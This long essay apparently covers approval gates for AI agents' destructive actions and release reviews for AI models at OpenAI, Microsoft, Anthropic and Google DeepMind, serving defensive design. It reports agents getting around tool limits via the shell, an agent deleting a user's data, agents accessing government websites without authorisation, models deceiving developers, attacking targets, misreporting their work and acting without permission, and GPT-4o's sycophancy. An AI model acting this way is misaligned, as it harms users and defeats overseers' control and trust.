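A list of forbidden commands will always have gaps. Overwriting every row with blanks destroys as much as deleting the rows, and an agent can comply with a rule against deletions that have no condition by adding a condition that every row meets. Allowing only listed commands and holding the rest for review follows the principle of fail-safe defaults and requires less foresight.

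In July 2026, Prisma, which makes a database tool for programmers, removed the tool's command for resetting a database. If a change would destroy data, the tool's update command still asks for confirmation when a person is at the keyboard and stops when no one is there. This is a good default for anyone who uses the tool, but an agent that has the database password can bypass the tool and send a deletion directly to the database. Agents in the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues similarly got around limits on built-in tools by using the shell.

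### Deadlines and emergencies

The gate puts a two-hour limit on pending requests so that old ones don't pile up until someone approves them all at once. Approvals expire after 15 minutes because the information the reviewer relied on may go out of date. A team can lengthen the request limit for people in other time zones without changing the approval limit.

Letting a request expire is the wrong outcome when waiting does harm. If a password has leaked, for example, the importer needs to disable it immediately. The team can decide in advance that the agent may disable any password without asking, provided staff can easily issue a new one. This standing permission for one narrow action is consistent with UT Austin's slides, which rule out treating an operator's absence as permission, because a person granted it beforehand.

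Other emergencies need a break-glass procedure, named after fire alarms behind glass. According to the slides, this requires stronger proof of identity, logging and a later review. At the importer, it might work like this. At 3 a.m. the live database runs out of space and stops taking orders. The engineer on call needs to delete a large log table, but no administrator answers. She uses a security key kept for this purpose and types a reason. The gate gives her 30 minutes of access and immediately messages every administrator and her manager. On the next working day, someone else compares the commands she ran with the reason she gave.

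The agent must not be able to start this procedure. The team should also count how often people use it. At Vanderbilt, overrides of the drug cabinet had become part of ordinary work, so one more attracted no attention. If engineers use the procedure every week, the normal route is too slow or the wrong people are on call.

### Defaults in GitHub and Amazon's tools

Teams can build much of this from products they already use, but several default settings leave a way around the reviewer.

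Many companies keep their code on GitHub, where a protected branch is a version of the code that people can change only under set rules. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists required review among the rules that an administrator can enable or disable. Even when review is required, two defaults weaken it. An earlier approval remains valid after new commits unless the team changes that setting, so a programmer or an agent can get approval for a harmless change and then add to it. Administrators are also exempt from the rules unless the team chooses to include them.

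GitHub has a separate review step for deployments, the automated jobs that install new code on live systems. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, and only one has to approve. Until October 2023, a reviewer who started a deployment could always approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced a setting that prevents this, but the team has to turn it on. By default, GitHub also lets administrators bypass the review and force a deployment, but a team can turn this off.

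The self-review setting compares accounts, so if an agent starts a deployment from its own account, the developer who instructed it counts as a different person and may approve. Whether that approval is a second opinion depends on who wrote the code. For the riskiest jobs, the team should list reviewers who did not give the agent its task.

If a team stores the live system's passwords in the protected GitHub environment, a job cannot read them until a reviewer approves, according to GitHub. This default is better than many custom-built systems. However, GitHub warns that jobs on a company's own machines are not isolated from each other. On a shared machine, an agent's job might find a password that an approved job left behind.

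GitHub also lets outside software decide on deployments. If that software does not respond within 30 days, the job fails, according to GitHub's *Configure custom protection rules*. AWS CodePipeline, Amazon's tool for releasing software, fails a manual approval if nobody answers it within seven days, the default limit. Both outcomes are safe, but a reviewer's information may be out of date after a wait that long.

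Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI agents, offers two kinds of pause. With user confirmation, the agent shows the proposed action to the person using it, who accepts or declines. This can catch a misunderstanding but doesn't add a second reviewer, because the same person made the request. With return of control, Bedrock hands the details of the action to the company's own program instead of carrying it out. That program can change the details, ask someone else or refuse, and return of control can support the full state machine if the company writes one. The developer has to choose either one for each action or group of actions.

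| Tool | Default to change | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub protected branches | No required review; old approvals survive new commits; administrators exempt | Require review, cancel approvals after new commits, include administrators |
| GitHub deployments | Requester may approve; administrators may bypass | Block both, and keep live passwords in the protected environment |
| AWS CodePipeline | Seven days to answer | Hours, with separate accounts for starting and approving |
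| Amazon Bedrock | No pause unless the developer adds one | Return of control for anything irreversible |

A team that forbids administrators from bypassing these rules needs a break-glass procedure first. Otherwise, during the first serious outage, an administrator will turn off the protection and may forget to restore it.

### Delay, absent reviewers and workarounds

A gate is most burdensome when it covers too many actions. UT Austin's slides sort actions by their consequences. An agent may read files and edit its own copy without asking. Shared work that is easy to undo, such as a draft, needs only a notification. For emails, grades and deployments, one person must approve the exact action, and permanent deletion needs two people or the emergency procedure. This sorting also keeps approval requests rare enough for reviewers to read.

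If each administrator answers within the deadline 80 percent of the time, 20 percent of requests will expire at a gate with one administrator. With two administrators, either of whom can approve, the figure falls to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If the gate requires two approvals, about 10 percent of requests will expire with three administrators, and the team would need five to bring that below 1 percent. These figures assume that administrators are absent independently, which is untrue at night and on public holidays. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data at 4:26 a.m., so a gate would probably have held the request until morning.

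People also look for ways around a gate that gets in their way. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepted the reasons for separate databases but found the separation annoying during rapid development and asked how to go back. Others suggested telling the agent to use one database for both, or pointing the live app at the development database. Another said the agent had successfully written them a script that pushed development data into production.

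A few forum posts cannot show how common this is, but they do show that users can undo the separation with the help of the agent it was meant to restrain. The first user wanted the two databases to hold the same data. A button that copied live data into development, with customers' details removed, would meet much of that need and require only read access to production. Blocking the workaround without offering something similar would probably lead users to find another.

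### Drills and unmatched deletions

A gate that has stopped working looks the same as one that nobody has challenged. Citigroup's disabled trading checks went unnoticed for four months. To find such failures sooner, the importer could keep a worthless table in its live database and regularly try to delete it in ways that should fail:

- Ask the gate to delete the table without any approval.
- Get an approval, then change the table's name in the request.
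- Use the same approval twice.
- Leave a request unanswered past its deadline.
- Have the requester try to approve.
- Connect to the database directly with every password and token found in the agent's workspace.

The last attempt would have exposed the token at PocketOS. If a control fails at a random moment, a monthly drill will find the failure after 15 days on average, and a weekly one after three or four. Because the table is worthless, a failed drill does no harm, and the team can test the real gate instead of a copy whose settings may differ.

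Between drills, the importer can compare the database's own log of every deletion with the gate's receipts. Every few minutes, a program checks each logged deletion for a receipt with the same command and a time within the approval period. If it finds none, it calls the person on duty. The search must start from the database's log, because a deletion that bypassed the gate will not appear in the gate's records. The agent must not be able to edit either record, and the comparison should not use the agent's own account of events.

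The importer should list routine deletions in advance, such as the nightly removal of temporary tables, so that the alert stays rare. It should also test the alert by having an administrator delete the worthless table without approval. If no call comes within five minutes, the alert is broken.

Even a working alert would have reached PocketOS after the nine seconds were over. Such an alert is useful only if someone can still undo the damage, so the drill should end with a timed restore of the table from a backup. Staff who have done this won't need an agent to tell them whether their data is recoverable.

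## Release reviews at Microsoft and OpenAI

The importer's gate can stop a deletion because the agent does not have the database password. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI relied instead on an agreement that a joint Deployment Safety Board would approve new AI models before release. But Microsoft had its own access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's unreleased language model, and tried it on Bing search users in India before the board had approved it.

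### Who prepares the evidence and who decides

A release review takes place after a model is built and before the public can use it. The developer's researchers test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, ask specialists to attack its safeguards, and often try it with a small share of users. A safety group studies the results and recommends a launch, more testing or stronger protections. Executives usually make the final decision, and directors can sometimes reverse it.

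The safety group's power depends on whether a launch goes ahead by default when the group's work is unfinished. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Tuesday, but the biological tests need another week. If the launch requires the group's approval, it is delayed until the group approves. If the launch goes ahead unless the group objects, someone has to argue for a delay on Monday, without test results, against colleagues who have already invited the press. Patriot's designers also had to choose between requiring approval and allowing a veto, but an incoming missile set their deadline, whereas a company sets its own launch date.

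A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so a bad release is easier to reverse than a missile launch. But the company cannot undo the conversations people have already had, and if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that define the model), it cannot stop other people from running the model.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described the Indian test while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but she was worried about the habit because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

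In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed that small Bing tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them later. If the first denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft had no easy way to look up which model Bing had been running.

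OpenAI's directors did not know about the test either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell them. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

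The directors relied on the chief executive to report on reviews that could delay his own products. They could have asked the safety board's members to send them each decision directly. Toner would then have seen one approval where Altman had mentioned three. The Indian test would have been harder to notice because the safety board had made no decision to send. To find it, someone would have had to compare the safety board's approvals with a list of the models running, just as the importer compares deletions with receipts.

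A second dispute concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, though some trial coverage merged it with the Indian test. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the safety board. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. David Schizer, a former law school dean and paid expert for Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer was assuming the lawyer's facts were true. Murati's testimony supports the claim about a false exemption, but it does not by itself show that the model was released without a safety review.

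An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had followed its release procedure, because the case was about whether the company's leaders had betrayed its founding mission. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's AI company.

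An exemption allows a release just as an approval does, so it needs the same proof. If OpenAI had required a written exemption from its lawyers, with a copy to the safety board, Murati would not have had to rely on what Altman told her. OpenAI could also have set its servers to block outside users from a model unless there was an approval or exemption on file for that exact version. Microsoft would have had to install the same check on its own servers, because OpenAI's check could not block a copy running in Bing.

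### Tests, previews and minor updates

Microsoft called its experiment in India a test. Engineers commonly try a new version on a small share of users before launching it, and they may not think of this as a release. But the difference is slight for the people who receive the answers. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so a test on 1 percent of them would have reached about five million people.

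Calling a release "experimental" can also delay part of a review. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report of its own, saying it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability. Neither case shows that the company skipped its internal review, but outsiders had no report to check while people were already using the models.

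Small updates can also add up to a large change. If a company reviews only updates that raise a risk score by more than two points, ten updates of two points each will raise it by 20 without a review. The timber company similarly avoided the importer's payment threshold by splitting its bill. The remedy is to compare each update with the last fully reviewed version instead of last week's version.

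Even a broad definition of release excludes what a model does before it reaches customers. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Employees had warned in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). A test that gives an agent internet access can harm people outside the company, so it needs its own review step before the agent starts.

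### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version praised users' bad ideas, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

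OpenAI described its review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The update had passed the company's standard automated tests, and its safety evaluations had found no problems. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so these testers had no score to support their impression. The company launched the update because of the favourable user results, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

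The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on users' approval. It had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and believed this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. People often enjoy agreement and praise, so a model that had learned to flatter would also do well in an A/B test of whether users liked it. The training and the test shared a blind spot, as Citibank's three reviewers did, and a larger test would have measured approval more precisely without removing that blind spot.

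The expert testers were the only reviewers in OpenAI's account whose judgement did not depend on a score or on users' approval. When a tester feels uneasy, a company could hold the update for a few days rather than cancel the launch, since almost any change in tone will bother someone. During the delay, the testers could collect examples and a separate group could rate them without knowing which version produced them. The delay would have done OpenAI little harm, because it expected the update to be subtle and had no urgent reason to ship it.

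### What OpenAI promised and how it has used the rule

OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to trying new versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

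In August 2025, OpenAI published sycophancy results for GPT-5, its next main model. GPT-5 scored 0.052 on OpenAI's test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. Publishing the score makes sycophancy harder to overlook, but it does not show that a bad score would stop a launch.

OpenAI provided stronger evidence on 28 September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

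News reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or scrapped it, but the difference is mostly in wording. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company gave up on that version but planned to build later ones from the same base model.

The decision is an example of a behaviour problem blocking a launch, and deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list. It was an easier case than GPT-4o because the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, so the researchers did not have to weigh a tester's impression against favourable scores. OpenAI has yet to show publicly that it would stop a popular model because of a tester's impression when the scores are good.

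A company that mainly checks whether a new model is worse than the last one can also keep selling a model that would not pass a fresh review. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the head of the institute's testing team noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real. A serious finding after launch should therefore reopen the original approval.

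### Safety tests that have to fit the launch date

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had given testers only a few days to check new models for serious risks. According to Storyboard18, these people complained that testing had become less thorough. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

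Both sides could be right about the facts, because a day of automated testing may achieve more than a day of manual testing. If testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and have the same chance of finding it each day, their chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60).

| Testing period | Chance of finding it at the old pace | Chance if automation makes testing five times as fast |
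|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 44% |
| 30 days | 39% | 92% |
| 180 days | 95% | Almost 100% |

On these invented figures, even a fivefold gain would not make up for cutting six months to a week. Automation also helps least with problems nobody has thought to test for, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. OpenAI could support its answer by running its new, shorter procedure on an old model with known dangerous abilities and reporting how many of them the procedure finds.

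The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI said these versions were "basically identical" to the released ones. That is probably true when the late changes are small, but GPT-4o shows that a change the company considers subtle can alter a model's behaviour. The gate described for database deletions rejects an approval if any character of the request has changed. That rule would be too strict for a model in daily development, but OpenAI could repeat a short set of the most important tests on the final version.

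OpenAI had also rushed GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that staff received invitations to the launch party before the testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The early invitations are more worrying than the short testing period, which can still produce a good test, because reviewers who know the party is already scheduled will find it harder to ask for more time.

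OpenAI resisted schedule pressure with GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt to make the technology sound powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. One refusal is weak evidence of how often companies resist schedule pressure, since there is no public count of the launches that safety staff wanted to delay.

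### Approval rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. These deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework does not track sycophancy, so the company's 2025 promise about behaviour depends on a separate process.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The directors have been able to reverse such decisions since the framework's first version in 2023, as Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the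 board. Google DeepMind's framework assigns it to internal councils. At all three companies, the people who can give final approval work for the developer or sit on its board.

The power to reverse a decision is a veto, and people can only use it on decisions they know about. OpenAI's directors could not object to the Indian test because nobody had told them about it. For its most dangerous models, the company could require the committee's signature before launch, which would replace the veto with consent.

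OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group can ask for further evaluation, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can do so without the group. The group therefore cannot stop a launch simply by not finishing its work.

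Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a fail-safe default. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people trying to make weapons. The rule let the company release the model without launching it unprotected or waiting indefinitely.

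In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop development whenever it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It argued that stopping would not help if less careful competitors carried on. The new version relies more on regular published risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviewers. Readers of a risk report can criticise a decision, but unlike the old promise, the report does not by itself require Anthropic to stop.

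Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires approval before general release once a model reaches a critical level of ability. The developer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the responsible council must find it adequate. But this requirement applies to general availability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the public as an experiment three weeks before Google published the first model card for it.

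OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar exception. Google DeepMind describes its measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry. It says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not contained, which is a much narrower commitment than publishing every exception.

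Companies have less reason to publicise smaller departures from their rules, although Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. A public log could list each missed test, the person who accepted the omission and the deadline for completing the test. If the company misses the deadline, the approval should lapse. Emergency exceptions should expire in the same way.

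The law now supports some of these promises. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still write a weak rule and comply with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets this law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation.

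### Approval from outside the company

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to make it. A developer loses customers when it delays a model, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. Even if OpenAI resists the pressure to release, a competitor may use the delay to get ahead.

Governments have begun to take part in release reviews. In June 2026, Altman told staff that the US government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" during its preview period, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). This very strict form of consent applied to a preview, a kind of limited release that company rules can miss. Approving each customer would be hard to extend to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

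Microsoft, which had tested GPT-4 in India without its joint board's approval, now wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes this alongside the developer's own evaluations and independent ones. Government testers have no product to sell, but they may lack staff or face political pressure to favour a national company. They will also sometimes miss a deadline. If the model can then launch anyway, the developer has a reason to submit its evidence late, but if it has to wait, an understaffed office could delay a harmless release for months. A law could set a fixed testing period that starts only when the developer's evidence is complete, allow one published extension, and require an explicit decision at the end.
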